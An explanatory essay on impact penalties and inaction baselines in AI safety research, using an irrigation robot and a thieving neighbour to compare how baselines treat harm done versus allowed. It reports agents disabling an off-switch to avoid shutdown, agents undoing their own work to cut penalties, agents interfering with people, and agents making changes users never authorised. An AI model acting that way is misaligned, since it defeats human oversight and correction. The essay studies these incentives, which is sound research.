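# Inaction baselines in impact penalties: harm done, harm allowed, and the treatment of people who defect

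## Impact penalties, baselines and a neighbour who defects

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent changes the world. The size of the change depends on the baseline, which is the state the world is compared with. Researchers often choose the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The penalty then applies to harm the agent causes but not to harm it could have prevented, which is close to the old moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

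Most of the research concerns accidents such as broken vases and boxes stuck in corners. The problem is harder when the agent shares its surroundings with a person who can cooperate with it or exploit it. Suppose the person takes the agent's supplies while the agent keeps helping them. A penalty measured against inaction gives the agent no motive to respond. It can only reduce the reward for responses that another part of the reward makes attractive. That part may be the agent's task or a reciprocity term, which rewards the agent for treating people as they have treated it.

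### Why designers penalise side effects

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, which it receives according to a rule the designer writes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described what goes wrong when the rule covers only the task. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path if that saves even a little time, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to expect unplanned changes to be bad on average. The present state of a room may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

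*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the task is the reason for building the agent. The environment part would have to cover everything else the agent might disturb, and a penalty on change is a rough substitute for it.

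Language-model agents doing office work also make changes that users haven't authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, in which a program compared every change a model made with a list of the changes the user had authorised. A model would fail this check if, for example, it cancelled a whole series of meetings when the user wanted to cancel only one. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the test counts any change made before asking a clarifying question as a violation on those tasks. On the unambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1%. The results are evidence that agents do more than people ask of them, but the test ignores how severe the consequences are, so it doesn't measure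 how well an impact penalty would restrain them.

### The penalty formula

The formula uses terms from reinforcement learning. A state is a description of the agent's environment at one moment. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state, sometimes at random. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy. Discounting multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 due in two steps counts as 8.1 now.

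Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as follows:

total reward = task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The actual state is the one the agent's action has just produced. The deviation measure d assigns a number to the difference between this state and the baseline state, and the weight β sets how much that number counts against the task.

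Their two examples show why the penalty needs a weight, β. In one, an agent can reach its destination slightly sooner by walking through a vase. In the other, an agent must break eggs to make an omelette. Both acts are irreversible, so a ban on irreversible acts would rule out both. A weighted penalty can deter the first and still allow the second. Suppose, with invented figures, that the short cut is worth 1 in task reward and the omelette 50, and that the broken vase and the broken eggs each count as a deviation of 5. At β = 1, the short cut scores 1 − 5 = −4 and the omelette scores 50 − 5 = 45, so the agent walks round the vase and makes the omelette. If β is below 0.2, the agent breaks the vase, and if β is above 10, it no longer makes the omelette.

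The usable range is hard to find in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. Outside a test environment, a designer would rarely have such a measure.

Current work uses the same form of reward under other names. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times a harm rate, and measures harm against a reference action that the designer specifies or a baseline policy supplies.

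### Doing nothing, and three baselines

A designer who wants to compare the world with one in which the agent did nothing has to define "doing nothing". The usual choice is the no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead imagine a world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. The two baselines can differ, as Lindner and colleagues note, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings, as when an idle robot blocks a doorway.

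Three baselines recur in the literature. Suppose a robot starts work on Monday morning and acts once a day, and on Friday evening we ask what effects it has had.

| Baseline | The state that serves as comparison on Friday evening |
|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | The world as it was on Monday morning |
| Initial inaction baseline | The world as it would be now if the robot had done nothing all week |
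| Stepwise inaction baseline | The world as it would be now if the robot had worked from Monday to Thursday and done nothing on Friday |

Amodei and colleagues sketched the starting-state comparison but called it very naive, because an agent under it would resist every other source of change, including other people's actions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency* to stop agents from finishing a job, collecting the reward and then undoing the job to return to the baseline.

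A stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. Immediately after the action the vase is still whole, so the comparison shows no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken whatever the agent did in the latest step. The baseline therefore also contains a broken vase, and the agent receives no penalty for the breakage.

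Designers deal with this by adding an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. When the agent puts the vase on the belt, a model of the environment runs forward twice. One run starts from the actual state and ends with a broken vase. The other starts from the baseline state, with the vase still off the belt, and ends with an intact one. The difference between the two runs is immediately added to the penalty for putting the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the runs at a single later step, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them over all later steps, with discounting. Their agents operated in gridworlds, which are small simulated grids, and had a perfect model for the forecasts, whereas a machine in a real field would be penalised according to a forecast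 that may be wrong.

Victoria Krakovna, writing on LessWrong as Vika (2020), says that the baseline marks what happens by default and is not meant to indicate what should happen. She was replying to a commenter's question about this on her post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise treats the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, separate from any standard for judging performance. Sometimes the default is terrible. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash.

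### Doing harm and allowing harm

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases. In one, a person pushes a victim's head under water and the victim dies. In the other, the victim is already in deep water and cannot swim, and a person who could save them does not. If the person had been absent, the first victim would have lived and the second would still have drowned. Most people would say the first person killed someone and the second let someone die.

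The philosopher Alan Donagan turned this thought into a test, which considers how things would have gone had the agent "abstained from intervening in the course of nature". The agent allowed the harm if it would have come about anyway, and did the harm if it would not have. If we replace "abstained from intervening" with "taken the no-op", the test is very nearly the stepwise inaction baseline. Under that baseline, a robot is penalised for holding someone's head under water but not for watching a stranger drown.

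Designers reached this result without taking a side on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, which consequentialists deny. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) grant that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but reason that these "don't count as side effects" because the agent does not cause them. They want to prevent interference, in which an agent stops events it did not cause, such as a human eating food, because those events would reduce its reward. Vika applies the same reasoning to a person who dies while the agent is not deployed, and does not count the death as part of the agent's impact.

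An inaction baseline matches the moral distinction only loosely, because doing and allowing do not line up neatly with acting and not acting. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by inaction. A benefactor who telephones her attorney to cancel a regular payment, and so lets a starving child die, arguably allows the death through an action, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about such cases. Under an inaction baseline, the call counts as a change however that disagreement is settled, because the money would have kept coming if she had done nothing, and so the penalty applies. For an agent under such a penalty, it therefore matters a good deal whether help stops by itself or someone has to stop it.

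### The irrigation robot and its neighbour

In game theory, to defect is to take advantage of another party's cooperation. A party can defect by withholding its share of a joint effort or by taking what belongs to the other.

In this example, a robot irrigates its owner's field from a tank and pumps water for a neighbour. On their own, the neighbour has a daily welfare of 4. Pumping adds 3. The neighbour can defect by taking water from the robot's tank, which adds 2 if nothing stops them. If the robot damages their crop, they lose 3. The effects add up, so a neighbour who receives pumped water has 7 a day if they leave the tank alone and 9 if they raid it. Each day, the robot's side loses 1 if it pumps, 0.5 if it locks the tank and 1 if it damages the crop.

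The numbers measure impact as a change in somebody's welfare, but it can be measured in other ways. The measures in the two papers by Krakovna and colleagues and the one by Turner and colleagues track what the agent itself could still achieve afterwards. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead adjusts an agent's reward by the future reward that others in the environment can expect, because a change that is good for one party may be bad for another. That measure is more natural for a dispute over water between two parties.

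Once the neighbour starts taking water, the robot has four responses.

| Response | What the robot does | Neighbour's daily welfare if they keep trying to take water | Robot's daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep helping | Pumps as before, leaves the tank open | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 1 |
| Withdraw help | Stops pumping, leaves the tank open | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 |
| Block | Locks the tank | 4 + 3 = 7 with pumping, 4 without | 1.5 with pumping, 0.5 without |
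| Impose a cost | Damages the crop, with the pump off and the tank open | 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 1 |

Blocking the neighbour deprives them only of the water they tried to take, while imposing a loss on them harms a crop that was already theirs.

The penalty by itself selects none of these as an answer to the theft, because no action can score better on it than doing nothing. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the no-op produces exactly the baseline state, so its deviation is zero, and a deviation is never negative. Turner and colleagues chose the baseline partly because it gives the no-op zero deviation. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proved a related result for a reward they designed, which uses the initial inaction baseline. In an environment without chance events, an agent that receives only this side-effects reward can do no better from the start than follow the baseline policy. A robot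 with a penalty and no other reward would do nothing, whether its neighbour was honest or a thief.

The starting-state baseline is an exception. The theft moves the neighbour's welfare away from its level on the first day, so if the measure counts gains as well as losses, the robot can reduce its penalty by stopping the theft. The initial inaction baseline can also give a robot that has already acted a reason to undo its own effects, whether or not anyone has defected.

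Otherwise the motive for kindness or retaliation has to come from elsewhere in the reward. Pumping lowers the robot's reward by 1 a day, so it will pump only if its task or a reciprocity term adds more than that. The task alone gives it enough reason to lock the tank once the missing water reduces the value of the owner's field by more than 0.5 a day. Damaging the neighbour's crop doesn't directly help the owner's field, so the robot would do it only if a reciprocity term rewarded it, or if it expected the damage to frighten the neighbour away from the tank and so save water later.

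## Choosing the baseline: which harms are charged and which are free

Suppose the irrigation robot's neighbour has a crop worth 4 units of welfare to them and loses all of it in one day. In one case, the robot drives over the crop. In the other, a fire burns the crop while the robot stands by with a full tank of water. The robot's penalty may differ between the two cases, even though the neighbour loses the same amount.

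### The same loss, caused and allowed

Let the deviation d be the neighbour's loss of welfare relative to the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline is the same day with the robot idle. If the robot drives over the crop, the baseline state still has a crop worth 4, so d is 4 and the penalty is 4β. If the fire burns the crop, the crop is missing from both states, because the fire would have burned it with the robot idle, so d and the penalty are both 0.

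In general, the penalty for an action a is β × d(s(a); s(no-op)), where s(a) is the state that follows a. The no-op has zero penalty, however bad the state it leads to. A harm that inaction lets happen therefore adds nothing to the penalty, while an action that adds a harm of size h incurs a penalty of βh. This is true even if the robot is busy with something else. If it waters its owner's field while the fire burns, the neighbour's crop is still missing from both states, so its loss adds no penalty.

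| Baseline | Robot drives over the crop | Fire burns the crop, robot stands by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | 4β | 4β |
| Initial inaction baseline | 4β | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | 4β | 0 |

The table shows the penalties on the day of the loss for a robot that has not acted before. Any penalty applies once under the stepwise baseline but recurs daily under the other two until the neighbour's welfare recovers.

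Suppose putting out the fire uses water worth 1 to the robot's side. With the starting-state baseline, the first day's penalty alone makes putting it out worthwhile if β is above 0.25. With either inaction baseline, no value of β does, because β multiplies zero, so any reason to put out the fire has to come from elsewhere in the reward.

Some harms that the robot causes also go unpenalized. If it drives over the crop on the day the fire would have burned it, the two states match, so the deviation is 0. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one that doesn't depend on the task.

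### Sushi: an agent that polices people

The starting-state baseline gives the robot a reason to fight the fire, but it also gives the robot a reason to prevent changes that people choose. Suppose the neighbour gives a quarter of the crop to a cousin, which lowers the neighbour's measured welfare by 1. The formula doesn't distinguish this loss from one caused by fire, so the robot incurs a penalty of β a day, which it can avoid by stopping the gift.

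Krakovna and colleagues, then at DeepMind, demonstrated this kind of interference with the Sushi environment in a revised version of their 2018 paper. The environment is a gridworld restaurant where a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions. A hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. One route to the goal passes through the sushi's square, which removes the dish from the belt. Another route of the same length leaves the dish alone, so the task gives the agent no reason to prefer either route.

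They paired each of the three baselines with three deviation measures. Unreachability is how hard it is to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach all possible states. Attainable utility is the change in the reward the agent could earn on a range of other goals. Each agent learned over 10,000 attempts, and the results are averages over 20 runs. A score of 1 means the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means it interfered.

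Without any penalty, the agent scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility, it scored 0 because it took the sushi away from the person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach states that contain it, which it could reach at the start. The unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the route. In both inaction baselines, the person also eats the sushi, and the agent scored close to 1 with every measure.

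The scores depend on the designers' view that the person should have the sushi. If the diner were instead a thief taking the owner's food, every square and move in the gridworld could stay the same, so an agent with an inaction baseline would leave the thief alone too.

### Vase: an agent that undoes its own work

The other environment, Vase, shows a fault in the initial inaction baseline. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized at every step after the rescue because an intact vase deviates from the baseline. After collecting the reward, the agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

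| Penalty | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting-state baseline | 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility; no interference with unreachability | Good with every measure |
| Initial inaction baseline | Close to 1 with every measure | Offsetting with 5 of 8 versions of the measures |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | Close to 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

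Two versions of the measures avoided offsetting under the initial inaction baseline. They penalise only irreversible losses, and the agent can always put a vase back on the belt, so rescuing it incurred no penalty that the agent could remove by putting it back. A third version gave mixed results, probably because the learning had not converged. The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because, on the step after the rescue, the vase is already off the belt in the baseline state, so leaving it there incurs no penalty.

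The initial inaction baseline has a similar effect in the burning crop example. Suppose the robot earns its task reward by putting out the fire on Monday, then drives over the saved crop on Tuesday. If the robot had never acted, the crop would have burned on Monday, so by Tuesday evening there is no crop in either the baseline or the actual state. The deviation is 0, and the robot receives no penalty for destroying the crop. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty is 4β, because the crop would have survived if the robot had done nothing on Tuesday.

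Offsetting can also be useful. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase indoors. We want the agent to prevent this by shutting the door, but the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to. They therefore recommend the initial inaction baseline, with a task reward that continues for as long as the task remains done, so that an agent rewarded whenever the vase is intact has a reason to keep it that way.

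Lindner and colleagues doubt that a continuing reward solves offsetting. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the harmful consequences of a finished task. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since the reward would stop. And many tasks have no finished state. The irrigation robot's task never ends, because the field needs water again the next day. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that designers need a new baseline.

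### A formal definition of interference

The 2020 paper also defines an interference incentive. Remove the task reward, so that the agent receives only the reward for avoiding side effects. Let W(π) be the total discounted reward that it can then expect from the start if it follows policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy π for which

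W(π) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no job to do could still gain by departing from the default.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two states, which we can think of as uneaten sushi (state 0) and eaten sushi (state 1). The world begins in state 0. Under the baseline policy it moves to state 1 and can't return, but the agent can instead hold it in state 0. The agent is rewarded for its ability to carry out an unknown future task, which will be to reach one of the two states. Holding the world in state 0 keeps both tasks possible. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent gains by doing this unless the task of reaching state 1 is at least ten times as likely as the task of reaching state 0.

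Their remedy is to reward only those abilities that the agent would also have had by default. They imagine a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. For a given future task, suppose that the real agent needs n steps to reach the goal from its current position and the reference agent needs n′ steps from its own. With discount factor γ, the real agent's reward for that task is

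γ^max(n, n′)

Since max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′, the reward is never larger than γ^n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in the same position as the reference agent, so it receives exactly γ^n′. No other policy can do better, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. In the sushi case, the reference agent has let the person eat the sushi, so it can never reach a goal that requires it. The real agent therefore receives nothing for such a goal, whether or not it saved the sushi.

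The method reduced interference in a later version of Sushi. An agent that computed the reward exactly interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. When a neural network estimated the reward, adding the reference agent reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

The proof holds only where nothing happens by chance. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase itself on all the others. Comparing with the average outcome can't achieve this. In the crop example, a 10% chance of fire would give the crop an average baseline value of 3.6. The crop would fall short of that baseline by 3.6, for a penalty of 3.6β, whether the robot stood by during a fire or drove over the crop when there was no fire. The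 penalty would therefore no longer distinguish between causing the loss and allowing it.

Krakovna and colleagues would compare the actual state with the future that would have happened if the robot had done nothing, with or without the fire. A programmer can do this in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do it anywhere else. Turner and colleagues' penalty compares forecasts instead, so inaction still incurs no penalty. The penalty for driving over the crop is then 3.6β, reduced by 10% because the crop might have burned. A robot that shares water with a neighbour faces the same difficulty, because the neighbour's choices are also uncertain.

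### A world in which the AI never started

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein use a baseline world in which the AI never starts. To make this world possible, they imagine sending the start signal through something unreliable, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty depends on the difference between two forecasts of the world, one if the signal gets through and one if it does not.

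If nobody else could have saved the crop from the fire, the robot again receives no penalty for standing by. The result can change if people would have responded to the robot's absence. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal fails, humans will probably try again to turn the AI on. An owner whose robot never started might also hire a farmhand, who might put out the fire. The baseline then contains a healthy crop, and a robot that stands by is penalized 4β for harm that its replacement would have prevented.

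One proposal is to seal the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. People would then behave the same whether it was on or off, and the owner would not hire a farmhand. This wouldn't work for a robot that waters fields, because people could see it working.

Exact comparisons have a further difficulty, which also affects no-op baselines. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should count as a low impact, because any number of small things could have swung such an election. They therefore look for changes that the AI could have predicted. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem for agents that predict very well. Where small disturbances have large effects,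 every action leads to a world quite unlike the one that would follow from inaction. The agent then stops acting if β is large, and may cause serious damage if β is small.

### Arguments about good and bad defaults

In July 2020, Adam Shimi asked whether an impact measure should give a value to its baseline. He pointed out that the default is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as the death of a pedestrian. Killing someone through inaction felt different to him from not killing someone through inaction. Vika replied that impact measures don't include such judgements, which a designer usually has to specify separately for each environment. Impact measures are an attempt to avoid that work. She thought part of Shimi's intuition came from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether his question would remain without it.

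The two defaults still differ when we describe them without the word "killing", because one ends with a dead person and the other does not. Vika also compared doing nothing with never having deployed the agent, but this comparison doesn't fit the case that prompted the question, in which the agent itself set a car moving towards a pedestrian. If nobody had deployed the agent, the car would not be moving. Just before the collision, however, the car will hit the pedestrian if the agent does nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty at that step under the stepwise baseline.

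Shimi then suggested comparing both braking and hitting the pedestrian with the current state, since a death is surely a bigger change than stopping. Alex Turner, who helped to introduce the stepwise baseline, liked the idea but thought it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running in the current state, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change. He proposed replacing the no-op with a simple trained policy that represents what should normally happen. If that policy puts out fires, a robot that stands by while the crop burns receives a penalty of 4β. But choosing that policy requires someone to decide that robots should put out fires, the sort of judgement Vika wanted to avoid.

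Krakovna and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, have disagreed about which baseline matches the ordinary idea of impact. Shah thinks that people feel an impact when they learn something that changes how good they expect their future to be, which makes the previous state a natural baseline. Krakovna replied that comparing against the previous state captures impact from all sources, whereas a penalty should cover only the agent's impact. In her example, one passenger on a bus steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. Compared with before the ride, you have a sore foot and no wallet. If the first passenger had done nothing, you would still have lost the wallet, so that passenger's impact is only the sore foot.

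Shah's counterexample was ordinary traffic. If we compare each driver with one who suddenly does nothing, every driver who stays awake at the wheel has an enormous impact on you by not causing a crash. Krakovna suggested comparing them with drivers who never left home. Shah replied that the roads would then be empty, so you would constantly feel the impact of being unable to speed along them. He preferred to compare an agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. He meant this as an account of how people talk about impact, not as a tested design for a penalty. Krakovna objected that expectations are subjective and hard to elicit.

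Their disagreement changes how standing by is counted in the fire example. If the robot has put out every previous fire, the neighbour probably expects it to put out this one. Standing by then causes a loss of 4 measured against that expectation, but no loss measured against inaction, however often the robot has helped before.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still mostly uses inaction as the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it penalizes the agent only once for each effect and never for not acting. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, compare each action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else.

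*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes inaction as the usual baseline in research on side effects. It also discusses Kosoy's 2021 proposal to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. If the human would have ordered the robot to put out the fire, a robot that stands by does worse than this reference agent.

Some recent methods have no counterfactual baseline but still treat actions and omissions differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks only the agent's own changes, so a harm that the agent fails to prevent would not appear in the results. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for specific forbidden actions, such as destructive commands. Their rule is to "penalize commission, never omission", where omission means a lack of progress on the task,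 not a failure to rescue anyone. A program can easily detect a forbidden command, but progress is hard to judge, and an agent penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by taking no steps.

In a test on computer tasks with a small language model, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, so the model did not become passive. It completed only around a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the test gives little evidence of how the penalty would affect a more capable agent. When Li and Shi trained with the penalty alone, task success fell to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty on actions is to stop acting.

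## Choosing the measure: gains, losses and whose they are

Suppose the robot does put out the fire. The neighbour then has a crop worth 4, whereas under the stepwise inaction baseline they would have none, so the robot has made them better off by 4. The deviation measure determines whether the robot is penalised for this. A designer has to decide whether to count gains as well as losses, and whose to count.

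### Gains and losses

Let Δ be the neighbour's welfare in the baseline state minus their welfare in the actual state. It is positive if the robot has made them worse off and negative if it has made them better off. A decrease-only penalty uses max(Δ, 0), which is zero for any gain. An absolute penalty uses |Δ|, which penalises a gain as much as a loss of the same size. A designer could also use Δ itself, so that a gain earns the robot a bonus. This is no longer purely a penalty, but some rewards for considerate agents work this way.

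The table shows how much each rule adds to the robot's reward for one day under the stepwise inaction baseline, before the cost of water.

| Rule | Robot drives over the crop | Robot puts out the fire | Robot pumps water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only | −4β | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute | −4β | −4β | −3β |
| Signed | −4β | +4β | +3β |

An absolute penalty penalises the robot as much for saving the crop as for destroying it. Fighting the fire also uses water worth 1, so the robot will do it only if its task or a reciprocity term adds more than 4β + 1. For a day's pumping, the threshold is 3β + 1. At β = 1, the penalty therefore raises the pumping threshold from 1 to 4, whether the neighbour is honest or a thief. A decrease-only penalty leaves the threshold at 1, so it doesn't discourage help.

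The signed rule treats harm done and harm allowed alike. The neighbour's baseline welfare is the same whatever the robot does that day, so it cancels out when the robot compares its options. Driving over the crop scores 4β less than leaving it alone, and letting it burn scores 4β less than saving it. An inaction baseline therefore distinguishes doing harm from allowing it only when the measure weights gains differently from losses of the same size.

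On this evidence, a decrease-only penalty seems clearly better for a robot meant to be useful to people. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that absolute penalties can obstruct desirable change more than decrease-only ones. The argument for absolute penalties is that they also penalize increases in what the agent itself can do.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

To measure the neighbour's welfare, a designer has to know what is good for the neighbour. Relative reachability and attainable utility avoid this by measuring what the agent could still achieve.

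Relative reachability starts from the reachability of one state from another. If the agent needs at least N steps to get from state x to state y, and nothing happens by chance, then

R(x; y) = γᵣ^N

where the discount factor γᵣ is at most 1. If the agent can never reach y, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach, however long it takes. The deviation measure is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the environment, of which there are |S|:

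d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases and four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, or both broken. An agent that starts with both intact can reach all four. Once it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the two states in which that vase is broken, so with γᵣ = 1 the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, three states are out of reach and the deviation is 0.75. The simpler unreachability measure would be 1 in both cases, because the agent can't return to the baseline state in either. An agent that has broken one vase would then have no reason to spare the second.

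That fault showed up in an experiment where the agent could reach its goal either by pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck permanently, or by taking a slightly longer path and pushing the box aside. With the unreachability measure, the agent pushed the box into the corner under all three baselines, but with relative reachability and attainable utility it took the longer path.

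Attainable utility replaces states with goals. Each goal r is a reward function, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if it pursued that goal. With a set of |G| goals, the measure is

d = (1/|G|) × Σ |V_r(baseline) − V_r(actual)|

The goals don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random and found that five were enough for their agent to avoid side effects in a small gridworld. They attribute this to correlation between goals, since an agent that wedges a box into a corner becomes less able to pursue many different goals, including the one the designer intended but failed to specify.

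Relative reachability is normally decrease-only and attainable utility is normally absolute, but either measure can be used with either rule. The rule makes little difference in the vase example. With γᵣ = 0.9, breaking the first vase gives a deviation of 0.475 under the decrease-only rule and 0.5225 under the absolute one. The absolute figure is slightly higher because breaking the vase puts the agent one step closer to the states in which that vase is broken. The rule matters much more when an action greatly increases what the agent can do.

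### The off-switch test

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld called Correction to test whether an agent would take such an action. The agent will be shut down after two steps, before it can reach its goal, unless it first disables an off-switch. The designers want it to leave the switch alone and fail the task, since people may need to shut down an agent whose reward they have written badly.

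If the agent does nothing, it is soon switched off and can no longer pursue any goal. If it disables the switch, it can still pursue every goal, so its abilities have increased relative to inaction. A decrease-only penalty is zero for this increase, whereas an absolute penalty is large. Krakovna and colleagues tested other combinations of baseline and measure in the same environment, which they call Survival Incentive.

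| Baseline | Rule | Result in Correction | Result in Survival Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Decrease-only | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |
| Initial inaction | Absolute | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollout | Decrease-only | Disabled the switch | Not tested |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollout | Absolute | Left it alone | Not tested |
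| Stepwise inaction, no rollout | Absolute | Disabled the switch | Not tested |
| Starting state | Absolute | Disabled the switch | Left it alone |

With either inaction baseline, every decrease-only agent disabled the switch. But the absolute rule alone was not enough, because the stepwise agent also needed an inaction rollout. Turner and colleagues explain why using a single goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent remains on. With a discount factor γ, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step before disabling it has a value of γ/(1 − γ), so the difference is only 1. At their discount factor of 0.996, these values are 250 and 249. A rollout compares disabling the switch with continued inaction, which ends in shutdown, so the penalty is close to the full 250.

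The conflicting results for the starting-state baseline may come from the penalty weights. In Turner and colleagues' test, the starting-state agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1, and their default was 0.67. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights of up to 300 and kept the best. They also report that the difference between the two rules disappeared in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode. So the evidence for the absolute rule consists of a consistent result in one very small environment and an argument that doesn't depend on the environment's details. In 2026, Overman and Bayati still described the absolute rule as a way to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

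This is a reason to penalise gains in the agent's own power, but not gains in a neighbour's welfare, since a neighbour with more water is no harder to protect from a badly designed robot. A designer could apply the absolute rule to the robot's abilities and the decrease-only rule to the neighbour's welfare. The robot would then be penalised for disabling its off-switch, while pumping would add nothing to the penalty on welfare. Neither set of experiments includes this combination.

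### The agent's options and other people's

Reachability and attainable utility can completely miss a loss to someone else. Suppose the robot parks across the neighbour's gate for a day, so the neighbour can't get into their field and loses a day's work. The robot can drive away at any time, so if nothing in the field changes permanently, it can still reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 is therefore 0.

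Driving over the crop counts towards the penalty because the robot can't put the crop back. But the size of the penalty depends on how many states the robot can no longer reach, so it would be much the same for a patch of weeds that nobody wanted. Likewise, harming a neighbour who has defected affects the penalty only by changing what the robot could do next.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues made this criticism in the 2022 conference version of *Be Considerate* and tested it in a simulated kitchen, where one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared three rewards for the agent preparing food. The first counted only that agent's own task. The second added its own ability to carry out future tasks, and the third instead added the next agent's expected return. The second reward is based on the future-task method that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020,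 but omits the reference agent.

Each cell below gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the next one. A negative number means steps saved.

| Scenario | Own task only | Own future tasks | Next agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: leaving the fridge open spoils the food | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
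| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

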